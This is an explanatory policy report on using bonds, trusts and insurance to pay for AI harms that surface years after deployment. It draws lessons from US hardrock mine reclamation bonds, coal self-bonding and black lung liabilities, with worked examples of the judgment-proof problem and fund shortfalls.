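# Financial Assurance for Slow-Emerging AI Harms, Judged by Mine Bonds and Asbestos Trusts

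## What financial assurance is and why delay weakens it

Financial assurance is money, or a third party's promise of money, that a company must secure in advance so that someone can pay for harm or cleanup if the company itself does not. US law demands it of mines, oil and gas wells, landfills, underground fuel tanks, oil-carrying ships and nuclear plants. James Boyd, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future who surveyed these rules in 2001, compares them to compulsory car insurance, minimum capital for banks and bail. The routine is similar across industries. In the mining and energy activities that GAO's *Financial Assurances for Reclamation* (2016) covers, a company generally provides the assurance before it starts work, in an amount based on the estimated cost of cleanup. The regulator reviews that amount from time to time and releases the assurance once the cleanup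 is complete. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress.)

Some lawyers and economists now propose the same tools for artificial intelligence. People may not notice the harm an AI system does, or be able to trace its cause, until years after the system's release, and by then the company that built it may be gone. Secured funds for mines, asbestos and waste dumps have already faced similar delays, with mixed results.

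Boyd distinguishes cleanup work that is known in advance from harm that may never happen. A landfill owner knows from the start that the site will need a cap, new vegetation and monitoring, and a bond can guarantee that work. Whether the landfill will poison a neighbour's well is uncertain, and insurance usually covers that risk. Harm from AI is mostly of the uncertain kind, so the instruments that work best for known cleanup jobs may not suit it.

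### The instruments

Cash is the simplest form of financial assurance. The company deposits money in an account at an independent bank for the regulator's benefit. If the company fails, the regulator draws on the account. Any money left after the work is done goes back to the company. An escrow account works the same way, with a neutral party holding the money until agreed conditions are met.

A trust fund also contains real money, but an independent trustee manages it and pays out only as the regulator directs. Companies often fill the fund over several years, so a company that fails early leaves it only partly filled. Boyd warns against trusts that stay in the company's own custody.

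With a letter of credit, a bank promises to pay the regulator up to a fixed sum on demand, and the company must then repay the bank. If the company has failed, the bank loses whatever its collateral does not cover. Letters usually run for one year and renew automatically as long as the company remains creditworthy. A well-drafted letter lets the regulator collect the money if the bank declines to renew and the company offers no replacement.

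A surety bond is a similar promise from a surety company, often an insurer. The surety pays, or in some cases does the work itself, only if the bonded company defaults. The bonded company must then repay the surety, according to *RCRA Financial Assurance*, a set of US Environmental Protection Agency training slides. A surety therefore assesses customers much as a lender does. The Office of Surface Mining, the federal coal mine regulator, notes that sureties weigh credit rating, experience and net worth, and that some demand collateral. Surety bonds made up about 76% of the $10.2 billion in assurances that US regulators held for coal mine cleanup in 2017, according to GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018).

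An insurer holds the premiums in its own reserves and typically pays valid claims whether or not its customer is solvent. It therefore has reason to base its price on the danger, whereas a surety mainly prices the chance of bankruptcy. Insurance can still fail to pay if the policy excludes the harm or cover has lapsed. Federal hazardous waste rules let an insurer cancel only if the company stops paying premiums, but failing companies are the most likely to stop.

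Some companies buy this cover from a captive insurer, an insurance company they own. GAO warned in 2005 that a captive's finances may depend on its parent's, so both could run short of money at the same time. It cited a 2001 finding by EPA's inspector general that a captive's policies did not adequately assure the closure of hazardous waste sites.

In a self-guarantee, which coal regulators call a self-bond, the company promises to pay and passes a financial test to show that it can. No third party or separate money backs the promise, so the guarantee is lost if the company fails. One version of the test, in EPA's *Financial Assurance Requirements for Hazardous Waste Treatment, Storage and Disposal Facilities*, requires, among other things, an investment-grade bond rating and tangible net worth of at least six times the estimated costs. A company that slips below the threshold is supposed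 to buy another form of assurance, but by then it may be unable to find or afford one.

In an industry pool, companies pay into a common fund that covers the obligations of members who default. GAO describes state pools for coal mines in which an operator posts a bond that may be smaller than the estimated cleanup cost and generally also pays the pool a fee on each ton of coal. A slump that bankrupts many members at once raises the claims on the pool and cuts its income.

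GAO ranked most of these instruments in 2005 for environmental cleanup:

| Instrument | Financial risk to government | Oversight needed | Cost to company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of credit | Low | Low | High |
| Trust fund | Low | Low to moderate | High |
| Surety bond | Low to moderate | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Insurance | Varies, higher with captives | Moderate | Moderate |
| Self-guarantee, or a parent company's guarantee | High | High | Low |

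The instruments that cost companies least leave the government with the most risk, which helps explain why companies lobby for self-guarantees.

### The judgment-proof problem

The case for assurance rests on both compensating people who are harmed and making companies more careful beforehand. A company is judgment-proof when it owns too little to pay the damages a court could award. Steven Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gave the standard account of how this weakens the incentive to take care. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will treat the accident as a $30,000 loss, because that is all a court can take.

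In the model, a company spends x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. An accident does harm L. Society is best off when the company minimises x + p(x)L. A company with assets A smaller than L minimises x + p(x)A instead, so it takes care as if the harm were only A.

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) illustrates this with a harm of 100. A precaution costing 2.49 cuts the probability of harm from 15% to 10%, which reduces expected harm by 5, so it is worth taking. An injurer with assets of 50 takes it because its expected payments fall by 2.5, slightly more than the precaution costs. An injurer with assets of 20 would save only 1, so it skips the precaution. This second injurer is also too willing to enter the business, because it expects to pay 3 in damages while imposing expected harm of 15 on other people.

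The figures above assume strict liability, under which the injurer pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it was careless. The injurer with 20 in assets can then spend 2.49 on the precaution and owe nothing, or skip it and expect to pay 3, so it takes care. Shavell shows in general that the problem is milder under negligence, though it returns once assets are low enough.

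Judgment-proof companies will not fix the problem by buying insurance voluntarily. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. This is the argument for making insurance compulsory. Shavell gives the example of someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, that person expects to pay $1,000. With a required $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000. If the insurer can observe how careful the customer is, cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves $500 in premium, compared with $100 in expected liability without insurance.

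When insurers cannot observe how much care an injurer takes, premiums do not reward it. In Shavell's model, compulsory full cover then leads injurers to take no care at all, because the insurer bears the loss. Whether insurers could observe care at an AI company is disputed. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that a specialised insurer covering a few large developers could do so for catastrophic risks, given a carefully designed mandate (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks). But a 2025 memo, *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, argues that in the early years underwriters rely on coarse measures such as revenue and sector, because models change quickly and loss data are scarce.

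The alternative is a minimum-assets rule, which bars any company with assets below a set amount. It does not reduce a company's incentive to be careful, since no one else takes over the loss. But it can exclude too many companies. Shavell imagines a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage but whose expected damage is only about $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would shut out owners who could easily afford the expected cost.

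Shavell finds that both kinds of rule tend to be undesirable when a company's victims are its own customers, because customers who understand the danger will pay less for the product, which gives the company a reason to be careful. This protects the users of an AI product only as far as they know the risk, and they mostly cannot know it when the harm takes ten years to appear. It also doesn't protect a job applicant rejected by an employer's software, since the applicant isn't the one buying it.

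### What delay adds

In these models, an accident happens and the injurer pays what it can, with no delay. Real harms can have a long latency, which is the time between exposure or deployment and the appearance of the harm. Asbestos is the standard example because its diseases appear decades after people breathe the fibres.

Suppose a company releases a product today that will cause $1 billion of harm in year 20, and the company has a 5% chance of failing each year. The chance that it still exists in year 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Without assurance, the victims face about a 64% chance that the company will be gone, however rich it is now.

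Delay also changes the company's incentives. At an interest rate of 4%, $1 billion in year 20 is worth about $456 million today. With a 36% chance that the company will still be around to pay, the expected cost to its owners is about $164 million. So even a company that could pay the full $1 billion today is largely judgment-proof for this purpose, and has reason to take care as if the harm were only about a third of its present value.

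A fund deals with the survival problem. If the company deposits $456 million today and the money earns 4% a year, there will be $1 billion in year 20 whether or not the company still exists. But the fund will fall short if the harm is larger than expected or the return is lower. If everyone had expected $500 million of harm, the company would have deposited $228 million, and half of a $1 billion loss would go unpaid. At a 2% return, the full $456 million would grow to only about $678 million.

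Spreading the payments brings back part of the original risk. To reach $1 billion at 4%, the company could pay about $34 million at the end of each year for 20 years. If it failed after ten payments, the fund would grow to roughly $600 million by year 20, leaving $400 million uncovered. Assuming the same 5% annual chance of failure, the company has a 40% chance of failing within those ten years.

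A surety bond would be cheaper only at prices set for safer customers. Boyd cites a 1994 government study that put the price of environmental bonds at about 1% to 1.5% of face value a year. At 1.5%, a surety would collect $15 million a year for as long as this company lasted, worth about $145 million today. Assuming the surety would owe the full sum in year 20 if the company had failed by then, its expected payout would be worth about $293 million today. It would have to charge around 3%, take a lot of collateral, or refuse the business.

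Underestimates are common even where engineers can inspect the site. US coal operators forfeited more than 450 cleanup assurances between July 2007 and June 2016. Regulators told GAO that the money covered the required work in about 52% of cases and fell short in about 22%; the rest were still undetermined (the figures leave out bond pools). Officials attributed some shortfalls to water pollution that nobody had counted when setting the amount. Regulators can ask for more money when an estimate rises, but only while the company can still pay. An AI regulator would have to estimate the cost of a harm that nobody had yet seen.

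### Late claims and two kinds of policy

The outcome of a late insurance claim can depend on a single clause. An occurrence policy covers injury that happens during the policy period, no matter how late the claim arrives. A claims-made policy covers only claims that arrive during the policy period or a short extension.

Suppose a company's AI software for planning radiation treatment sets a dose too high in 2027 and damages a patient's tissue. The patient learns the cause in 2039 and sues. If the company held an occurrence policy in 2027, that policy covers the claim, even if the company dropped its cover in 2030 or closed in 2034. A claims-made policy from 2027 would pay nothing. The company would need a policy in force in 2039 that covered errors made 12 years earlier, and it would not have one if it had closed in 2034.

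Boyd concludes that occurrence cover provides better assurance, but says insurers like to avoid it because it makes their exposure larger and less predictable. Its protection is also limited because the insurer must still be in business when the claim arrives, inflation erodes the value of the payout, and the parties may dispute which year's policy covers an injury that develops gradually. Still, for harm that surfaces late, it is the only one of the two that a company can buy at deployment and then leave in place.

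### Slow-emerging AI harm

Slow-emerging AI harm is harm that an AI system causes but that people notice, or can trace to the system, only years after its deployment. Paying for it is difficult because the money must still exist by then and someone must connect the injury to its cause. The total may be as large as for a sudden catastrophe, such as an AI-driven attack that shuts down a power grid. Such a catastrophe has a date and usually an obvious victim, so the difficulty is the size of the bill.

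Under US hazardous waste law, EPA already makes a similar distinction between "sudden" accidents, such as fires and explosions, and "nonsudden" ones, such as waste leaking from a pond into groundwater over a long time. Every treatment, storage or disposal site must carry at least $1 million of liability cover per sudden accident. Landfills and other land-based units must also carry at least $3 million per nonsudden accident. Proposals for AI do not always make this distinction. Trout favours a mandate aimed at catastrophic rather than routine risks, which could leave out a harm made up of many small injuries.

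Five candidates recur in discussion of AI, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Companion chatbots may affect the children who use them. Families have alleged acute harm in lawsuits against Character.AI over the deaths of minors who used its chatbots. No one yet knows whether years of using these products change how a child forms friendships or copes with distress, because the products are too new for anyone to have followed their users into adulthood.

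Biased decisions can accumulate unnoticed. Obermeyer and colleagues showed in Science in 2019 that an algorithm US health systems relied on gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients, because it predicted spending on care rather than illness. No patient could have discovered this from their own case, because finding it took the records of thousands. This is the best documented of the five, and it fits the definition closely.

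Researchers have also documented AI diagnostic tools missing cases. It is reasonable to infer from diagnoses missed by humans that some of these errors will surface late, as when a doctor finds a tumour years after software overlooked it.

Flaws in AI-written code can also cause harm slowly. Pearce and colleagues reported in 2021 that about 40% of the programs an early version of GitHub Copilot wrote in security-sensitive tests contained vulnerabilities. Such a flaw can sit in working software for years before an attacker finds it, and the loss will then be hard to trace to an AI model unless someone recorded which lines the model wrote.

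The last candidate is the release of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Once people have downloaded copies, the developer cannot recall them. Some misuse is documented. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported in 2023 that offenders were using openly available image models to make sexual abuse imagery of children. Graver outcomes, such as a model released today helping someone build a weapon ten years from now, remain conjecture. They would also be the hardest to assure, because the developer would have no way to reduce the risk after release.

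## Hardrock mine bonds and the cost of endless water treatment

Hardrock mines produce metals such as gold, silver and copper. US regulators require mine operators to post bonds for reclamation, which means reshaping the land, replanting it and treating polluted water. Engineers can estimate the cost of earthmoving in advance, but the cost of water treatment is harder to predict. When mining exposes rock containing sulfide minerals to air and water, sulfuric acid forms and carries dissolved metals into streams. The pollution may take years to appear and can then continue for centuries.

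A regulator bases the bond on the operator's reclamation plan. The regulator's engineers estimate the cost of the work from standard cost books, software and experience at other mines. They add the cost of hiring and supervising a contractor, since the state would need one if the operator failed. The operator then reviews the figure. In Montana, the two sides have usually agreed on an amount by the time the state formally proposes it, according to *Metal Mine Bonding in Montana* (Mitchell, 2004), a staff report to a state legislative council. The state agency had one engineering position dedicated to these calculations.

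### Summitville

The Summitville gold mine lies above 11,400 feet in Colorado's San Juan Mountains. Its operator, a subsidiary of the Canadian company Galactic Resources, planned to pile crushed ore on a waterproof liner and trickle cyanide solution through the heap to dissolve the gold.

The company applied for a full-scale permit on August 31, 1984, and Colorado's Mined Land Reclamation Board approved it on October 25, before the public comment period had ended. *The Summitville Story* (Danielson, Alms and McNamara, 1994), written while Danielson was the board's chairman, gives a detailed account of what followed. The company had taken its rain and evaporation figures from other locations, as state rules allowed. Those figures implied that the heap would tend to dry out, but more water fell on it than evaporated.

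Contractors laid the liner through the winter of 1985–86, amid snowslides and subzero cold, and it tore. Leaching began on June 5, 1986. Six days later the company reported cyanide beneath the upper liner, and by June 18 the lower liner was clearly leaking too. A large amount of ore already sat on top, and the company argued that moving it would be uneconomical. The state let it pump the escaping liquid back onto the heap instead, and the heap slowly filled with water. The company tried treating the water and later spraying it on nearby land, but neither worked well enough.

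In December 1992 the company declared bankruptcy with 11 days' notice. The heap would overflow unless the pumps kept running through the winter, so EPA took over, at an average cost of $30,000 a day.

The state held a $4.7 million bond, which it had obtained only after lengthy negotiations. Of that, $913,000 was a credit for the salvage value of mining equipment. The equipment proved nearly worthless, the county already had tax liens on it, and the cleanup crews needed it at the site. The original bond calculation had also left out the cost of detoxifying the heap and treating water.

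Estimates of the cleanup cost kept rising. The Northern Miner's *Cleanup costs to $60m* gave an early range of $50 million to $60 million, and Danielson and colleagues reported up to $120 million in 1994. By 2018 the cleanup under Superfund, the federal programme for contaminated sites, had cost $250 million, according to Finley's *Summitville Mine Superfund Site update* (2018). Two later articles published by Colorado College give totals of $300 million and $360 million. Even $250 million is more than 50 times the bond. The public did not pay the full amount, because the investor Robert Friedland, whom the campaigning website Mines and Communities describes as the operating company's main owner, eventually contributed about $20 million.

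Colorado was due to take over water treatment at the Summitville mine in 2021, including an $18 million treatment plant and an annual bill of about $2 million, according to CPR News' *EPA Tells Colorado To Take Over The Summitville Mine Cleanup* (2018). When EPA invited comments for its latest five-year review, due by December 2024, construction was complete but the plant was still treating the water.

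The leak emerged quickly, and regulators knew about it within two weeks of the start of leaching. But closing the mine would have left them with a site that the bond could not pay to clean up. Danielson and colleagues argue that this "fatally weakened" the regulators' bargaining position, so they negotiated with the company for six years while the damage grew. Regulators also had little profit to pursue, because the mine cost $200 million to build and its gold sales netted only $120 million, according to The Northern Miner's *The Summitville story*.

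### Zortman-Landusky

Pegasus Gold ran the neighbouring Zortman and Landusky mines in Montana, just south of the Fort Belknap Indian Reservation, from 1979. Serious acid drainage was discovered at both in the early 1990s, more than a decade after mining began. Lawsuits led to a 1996 settlement that required Pegasus to build water treatment plants, post a bond to run them for 20 years and set up a trust to pay for treatment after 2017. The company filed for bankruptcy in January 1998.

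The money for earthmoving was nearly enough. Mitchell (2004), in *Zortman & Landusky Mines*, puts the two main reclamation bonds at $29.6 million. The government's preferred plan needed another $22.5 million, but competitive bidding, other savings and more than $5 million in federal money had cut the gap to about $1.5 million by June 2004.

The funding for water treatment was much further off the actual cost. The 20-year bond paid a fixed $731,321 a year, but running the plants cost between about $758,000 and $1.2 million each year from 1999 to 2003. The state's contractor expected the cost to reach $1.8 million in 2017. Pegasus had also posted no bond for a separate system to treat cyanide, nitrate and selenium, because nobody had anticipated the need for one.

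The trust was supposed to be worth $14.8 million in 2017. Mitchell calculated that at a 5% return it could pay out about $800,000 a year until 2060. At the contractor's $1.8 million a year, it would last about 11 years. State consultants concluded in 2004 that the trust needed another $11.1 million, invested at 6% from January 2005. That sum would have grown to about $23 million by 2017, so Pegasus had provided well under half of what the state expected to need.

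New damage also appeared after the company had gone. Water quality in Swift Gulch, a stream beside the Landusky pit, began to decline in about 1999, and tribal officials reported that the stream's pH fell from 7.5 to 3.7. In 2004 investigators had still not determined the cause, and nobody was capturing or treating the polluted seeps.

*Cleanup costs at Zortman-Landsky gold mines continue to mount* (Puckett, 2018) reported that cleaning up the two mines had cost $77 million by 2018, almost $50 million of it public money. Mountain Journal put the total at $80 million to $85 million by 2022 and reported that regulators saw no end to water treatment.

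Even existing bonds were hard to collect. Warren McCullough headed the state bureau that had to recover more than $80 million in surety bonds for four Pegasus mine complexes. In *Lessons Learned in Montana* (2003), he warns that insurers may prefer long litigation to paying claims of several million dollars, while the bills for water treatment keep arriving. He recommends bonds that pay out at once, as a lump sum, with no cap on individual items. Bankruptcy trustees could also sell equipment that the cleanup needed.

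Surety bonds then became more expensive. Montana legislators heard in January 2004 that the annual price of a mine bond had risen from about $6 to nearly $64 per $1,000 of coverage, and that fewer companies would issue one.

### Why the estimates run low

The operator usually knows the site best and pays for the bond, so it has little reason to volunteer bad news. At Summitville, the company chose how much environmental data to submit. It also described the mine as a "zero discharge" facility, which meant it didn't need a water pollution permit and kept the state's water regulators out of the original review.

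The law can also prevent regulators from adding a margin for surprises. Colorado based its bonds on the estimated cost of the planned reclamation, and its board could not consider the possibility of an unpredictable disaster. Danielson and colleagues doubt that even the most careful review in 1984 would have produced a large enough bond. After the Pegasus bankruptcy, a Montana legislative committee proposed adding 10% for unforeseen costs. The legislature refused, and Montana bonds still could not cover problems that were not "reasonably foreseeable". Under the same rule, a bond for an AI system would leave out any harm nobody had yet identified.

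Long-term water treatment was added to mine bonds late, even where experience should have suggested including it. Mitchell cites a report that 10 of Montana's 13 major mines would need some form of long-term treatment. The state's estimate for the Troy mine rose from $2.8 million to $20.2 million in 2000, partly because the original plan had left out water treatment. The operator posted an interim bond of $10.5 million while studies continued.

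Indirect costs are another source of error. Montana found that it had to add as much as 30% to 40% to a bond to cover its own costs. Walkins and Oppenheimer (2019), of the Idaho Conservation League, compared official guidelines for indirect costs. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which manages much of the federal land in the western states, allowed 29% to 44%, while the Forest Service allowed 39% to 128%. Under these guidelines, the total for $10 million of direct work could be $12.9 million to $22.8 million.

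Corrections to a bond can also come too late. In June 1998 the agencies tried to raise the Zortman-Landusky bonds to close a gap of $8.5 million. Pegasus, already bankrupt, appealed, and the agencies never received the money. A regulator can threaten to suspend a mine's permit, but Mitchell points out that this threat doesn't work on a mine that has already stopped operating.

### The price of treatment without end

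A fund that must pay a fixed sum C every year forever, from its earnings alone, needs C/r today, where r is the annual return. For Summitville's $2 million a year, that comes to about $67 million at a return of 3% and about $29 million at 7%. A $40 million bond would therefore more than cover the work at 7%, but would fall about $27 million short for the same work at 3%.

Inflation makes the gap wider. If costs grow at a rate g, the fund needs C/(r − g).

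| Annual return | Fund needed if costs stay flat | Fund needed if costs rise 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $67 million | $200 million |
| 5% | $40 million | $67 million |
| 7% | $29 million | $40 million |

If a regulator assumes a 7% return and collects $28.6 million, but the money earns only 3%, the fund will run out in about 19 years even if treatment costs stay flat. The company that paid into it may have closed long before then, so taxpayers would have to cover the shortfall. But assuming 3% from the start would make a solvent operator tie up another $38 million that it may never have needed to set aside.

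The table also leaves out the cost of replacing equipment. Replacing an $18 million plant every 30 years would add about $13 million to the fund at 3%, or $3 million at 7%.

Montana calculates the cost of long-term treatment over 100 years, and McCullough says that spending after that has little effect on the total. This is true if the fund earns a high return. If annual costs stay flat and the fund earns 7% a year, the years after the first century account for about 0.1% of the fund. At a 3% return they account for 5%, and if costs also rise by 2% a year, their share is 38%.

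### What the federal audits measured

The record on federal land looks much better than these two cases. In November 2007 BLM held about $982 million in assurance for 1,463 hardrock operations and reported that 52 of them were short by a combined $28 million. GAO's *Hardrock Mining* (2008) put the gap at $61 million. BLM had compared total assurance with total estimated costs, so surpluses at some mines hid shortages at others. For example, if two mines each need $10 million and have posted $13 million and $5 million, together they appear to be $2 million short. But if the second operator fails, the regulator cannot use the first one's bond and is $5 million short.

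BLM was slow to fix the calculation. GAO's *Hardrock Mining* (2011) found financial assurance for 57 operations short by a total of $24 million, almost all of it in Nevada, while BLM's own report showed a surplus of $7 million.

Still, about 96% of operations had enough assurance to cover their estimated costs in both audits. The shortfall also shrank as the total assurance grew. By October 2017, BLM held more than $3 billion, about $11 million less than it estimated it needed, according to GAO's *Hardrock Mining* (2019). The Forest Service held another $251 million in November 2018, but GAO could not judge whether that was enough because the cost estimates were in more than 500 paper files across 14 states. In response, both agencies changed their record systems by 2021.

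Governments also tightened the rules after the failures. In 1993 Colorado abolished the salvage credit and let its board refuse a permit over unresolved environmental concerns. Since 2001 BLM has required all operators to post enough assurance before they start to pay an outside contractor for the reclamation. In 1999 Montana removed a per-acre limit on bonds and required a full review of each bond at least every five years. From 2001 it also required operators disputing an increase to post at least half of it before getting a hearing.

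But these audits compared bonds with estimates, so a mine counted as fully covered even if its estimate was far too low. Montana's legislative auditors examined the Pegasus bonds in December 1997 and found the calculations consistent with the state's method. Pegasus filed for bankruptcy the next month. If true costs on BLM land had been 10% above the estimates, the 2017 shortfall would have been roughly $300 million instead of $11 million, although taxpayers would lose money only where operators defaulted.

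Errors of 10% would be small by Montana's experience. Mitchell lists ten mines and quarries whose bonds the state revised between 2000 and 2004. At six of them, where the stated reason was a routine five-year review rather than an expansion or permit change, the combined bonds rose from $8.4 million to $37.2 million. Some of that increase may reflect stricter rules or more disturbed land, but each site could have appeared fully covered the day before its review.

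Abandoned mines are a harder test of financial assurance because someone still has to reclaim the site. In a 2005 report, GAO examined 48 operations on BLM land whose operators had stopped work without doing so. Reclaiming the 43 sites with cost estimates would cost about $136 million, and financial assurance had paid or guaranteed $69 million, roughly half. Some operations had posted nothing, some had posted too little, and some assurance providers had gone bankrupt, including a Nevada operator whose self-guarantees of $4.2 million became worthless. Many of these mines began before the 2001 rules, so newer ones may be better covered.

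Half is still far more than governments usually recover without a bond. Federal agencies spent $119 million on abandoned hardrock mines in fiscal years 2017 to 2021, and private parties repaid less than 3.4% of it, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Many of those mines are very old and have no owner left to pursue.

The newer rules have not prevented large gaps. Montana Tunnels, another former Pegasus mine, had a bond of $16.2 million in 2003 and last operated in 2008. *Montana Tunnels* (Montana DEQ, 2025) records that the state did not propose raising the bond to $39 million until 2017. The operator did not post the increase. *DEQ initiates bond forfeiture at Montana Tunnels* (Adams, 2024) reports that the operator filed for bankruptcy in December 2022. The state held $19.8 million, including $3.4 million in property, against an estimated cost of $36.6 million, according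 to Montana DEQ's undated *Montana Tunnels Briefing*.

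## Coal companies that guaranteed their own cleanup and black lung payments

The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 requires coal operators to restore the land they mine and to post financial assurance for the cost, but it lets each state decide whether to accept self-guarantees, also called self-bonds. The Bureau of Land Management stopped accepting self-guarantees from hardrock mines in 2001. GAO compared the federal rules for four kinds of mining and energy development in 2016, and only the rules for surface coal mining allowed self-guarantees.

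Some of the same companies also guaranteed their own payments to miners with black lung, a disease that may not appear until years after a miner leaves the job. A run of bankruptcies between 2014 and 2016 tested both kinds of guarantee. Companies mostly replaced the cleanup guarantees with firmer ones before taxpayers had to pay, but the black lung guarantees left a federal fund with hundreds of millions of dollars in unsecured liabilities.

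### The financial test

To self-bond, a company needs a record of solvency and continuous operation. It must also have a bond rating of A or higher, a net worth of at least $10 million, or at least $20 million in fixed assets in the United States. Its self-bonds may not exceed 25% of its tangible net worth in the country.

The Office of Surface Mining approved these rules in 1983. According to a 2018 GAO account, the office believed some coal companies were sound enough that they were unlikely to go bankrupt, and it wanted a test that regulators could apply without employing financial experts. Self-bonds are also cheap for companies. In 2017, eight states held $1.16 billion in self-bonds, about three-quarters of it in Wyoming, Texas and North Dakota.

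The test relies on a company's past accounts, which may cover only part of the business. A subsidiary can qualify on its own figures without submitting its parent's, although a parent in trouble may drain the subsidiary's assets. Self-bonds are limited to 25% of a company's tangible net worth nationwide, but state regulators generally look only at what the company does in their own state. A company with $2 billion in tangible net worth may self-bond up to $500 million, but three states that didn't check with one another could each accept $300 million, for a total of $900 million.

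A fall in the price of coal does more damage than either gap. Suppose a company with a tangible net worth of $4 billion has $1 billion in self-bonds, the most it is allowed. Coal prices drop and it writes off $3 billion. Its limit falls to $250 million, so it must find $750 million of outside assurance just after losing three-quarters of its net worth. Banks and sureties can see those losses and will demand collateral or turn the company away.

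If only one company is failing, a competitor may buy its mines and take on its obligations. When the whole industry shrinks, buyers are scarce and every self-bond a regulator holds weakens at once. US coal production fell from about 1 billion tons in 2014 to 728 million in 2016, the lowest level since 1978, according to GAO's *Black Lung Benefits Program* (2020). The Bureau of Land Management had already banned self-guarantees for hardrock mines because it judged them less secure than other assurance, especially where commodity prices fluctuate.

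### What happened to the self-bonds

Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, three of the largest US coal companies, filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016. Together they had about $2 billion in self-bonds.

Federal rules require a company that no longer qualifies for self-bonding to replace its self-bonds or to stop mining and reclaim the site, but closing a mine cuts off the income that might pay for its cleanup. In 2015, Wyoming ordered one operator to replace a $411 million self-bond, and the operator entered bankruptcy without doing so. The state decided that reclamation was more likely if mining continued, so it let the company keep mining without valid assurance. In return for holding off enforcement, Wyoming got a promise of priority over other creditors for $61 million, about 15% of the self-bond, if the company liquidated.

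The operator replaced the self-bond as part of its bankruptcy settlement, about 17 months after the state's order. In October 2017 the Interior Department reported that all three companies had completed their reorganisation plans and had replaced, or were expected to replace, all their self-bonds with other assurance. The financial test had failed, but the public was not left with a $2 billion bill.

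But the companies could replace their self-bonds only because they survived. If the Wyoming operator had liquidated, the state would have had to seek its money in bankruptcy court. GAO warned that a state in that position may recover only part of a self-bond, or none of it.

In August 2016 the Office of Surface Mining advised states to accept no new self-bonds until the coal market settled, which the office did not expect before 2021. It soon withdrew the advice, after a presidential order to review rules that burdened energy production. Virginia independently stopped accepting self-bonds.

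GAO recommended in 2018 that Congress abolish self-bonding, and the Interior Department neither agreed nor disagreed. A 2024 House bill to abolish it never left committee. In February 2026 GAO still listed the recommendation as open and found no bill in the current Congress that would carry it out.

The case for self-bonds is that making a sound company pay for outside assurance wastes money, since it will probably do the cleanup anyway. The Bureau of Land Management answered in 2001 that a company strong enough to pass the test should have little trouble getting another form of assurance. If it does have trouble, the regulator learns something about the company that its accounts did not show.

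### Sureties and pools

When a surety bond replaces a self-bond, the surety takes over the risk that the coal company will fail. Sureties already backed about three-quarters of all coal assurance in 2017. Most of the cash, letters of credit and other collateral was in Texas. Elsewhere, surety bonds made up about 87% of coal assurance, so the system depended heavily on sureties staying solvent.

Regulators told GAO that they sometimes struggled to judge a surety's finances. A surety that has bonded many coal mines is exposed to the same slump as a state that has accepted many self-bonds. Unlike the state, it can protect itself somewhat by spreading its business across industries and demanding collateral. But if it asks for more collateral when coal prices fall, it may push its weakest customers into default. If it stops writing bonds for coal, even healthy operators may be unable to get new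 permits.

In 2017, West Virginia held $971 million in assurance for coal mines, including $802 million in surety bonds and $140 million in self-bonds. It is one of six states with a bond pool or similar arrangement, in which fees on coal top up bonds that may be too small to cover the cleanup. Maryland is an exception because it requires a bond for the full estimated cost and uses its pool only as a supplement.

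Federal rules require a pool to have enough money for every site in default at any time. A pool can meet this standard for years and then miss it badly. Suppose it has 20 mines, each of which would cost $10 million to reclaim and has a $4 million bond, leaving the pool to cover the other $6 million if the mine fails. Each mine produces a million tons a year and pays 15 cents a ton, so the pool collects $3 million a year, enough to cover one failure every two years. Then five mines default in a slump and the other 15 cut their output by a fifth. The pool now owes $30 million and collects $1.8 million a year, so it would need almost 17 years to pay, even if no other member failed. Doubling the fee would halve the time but also raise costs for the mines still operating.

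West Virginia's pool is exposed to this risk because mines there fail often. West Virginia, Kentucky and Pennsylvania accounted for most of the financial assurance for coal mines that operators forfeited between 2007 and 2016. State officials told GAO that these states had many mines, including small ones whose operators may have had little money.

Coal law also leaves a large cost, the treatment of long-term water pollution, out of a mine's original bond, because regulators are not allowed to approve a mine they expect to cause such pollution. AI assurance could have the same gap if a regulator approved only systems it believed were safe and then set the amount of assurance on that assumption.

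### Black lung

Coal workers' pneumoconiosis, or black lung, comes from breathing coal mine dust and can progress after a miner stops working. The Black Lung Benefits Act requires coal companies to pay cash benefits and medical costs for miners totally disabled by the disease. The company responsible is generally the last one that employed the miner for at least a year and can afford to pay.

Every operator must secure these payments in advance, either by buying insurance or by getting the Department of Labor's permission to self-insure. A self-insured operator pays claims itself and posts collateral in case it fails. If no responsible company can pay, the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund does. The fund gets most of its revenue from a tax on coal sold in the United States. Like a bond pool, it loses revenue as the industry shrinks, even though former miners continue to fall ill. It has borrowed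 from the Treasury almost every year since 1979, including about $1.9 billion in fiscal year 2019. That year, the fund paid benefits to 13,335 people, and coal companies paid benefits to 7,985. Another 4,380 were receiving interim benefits while their cases continued.

GAO traced eight coal companies that filed for bankruptcy between 2014 and 2016. Three of them, all self-insured, shifted liability to the fund:

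| Company | Collateral | Estimated liability shifted to the fund | Collateral as share of liability | Estimated beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Natural Resources | $12 million | $494 million | 2.4% | 1,839 |
| James River Coal | $0.4 million | $141 million | 0.3% | 490 |
| Patriot Coal | $15 million | $230 million | 6.5% | 993 |
| Total | $27.4 million | $865 million | 3.2% | 3,322 |

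The $865 million is an estimate of what the fund will pay over several decades. In June 2019, GAO reported that the department's estimate was $313 million to $325 million. The estimate more than doubled within months because miners were winning more of their claims, medical costs were rising faster, and the department changed its discount rate. The earlier figure for Patriot also left out future claims.

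The other five bankruptcies cost the fund nothing. Arch, Peabody and Walter Energy were self-insured too, but a reorganised company or a buyer took on their black lung liabilities. The remaining two, Energy Future Holdings and Xinergy, had commercial insurance.

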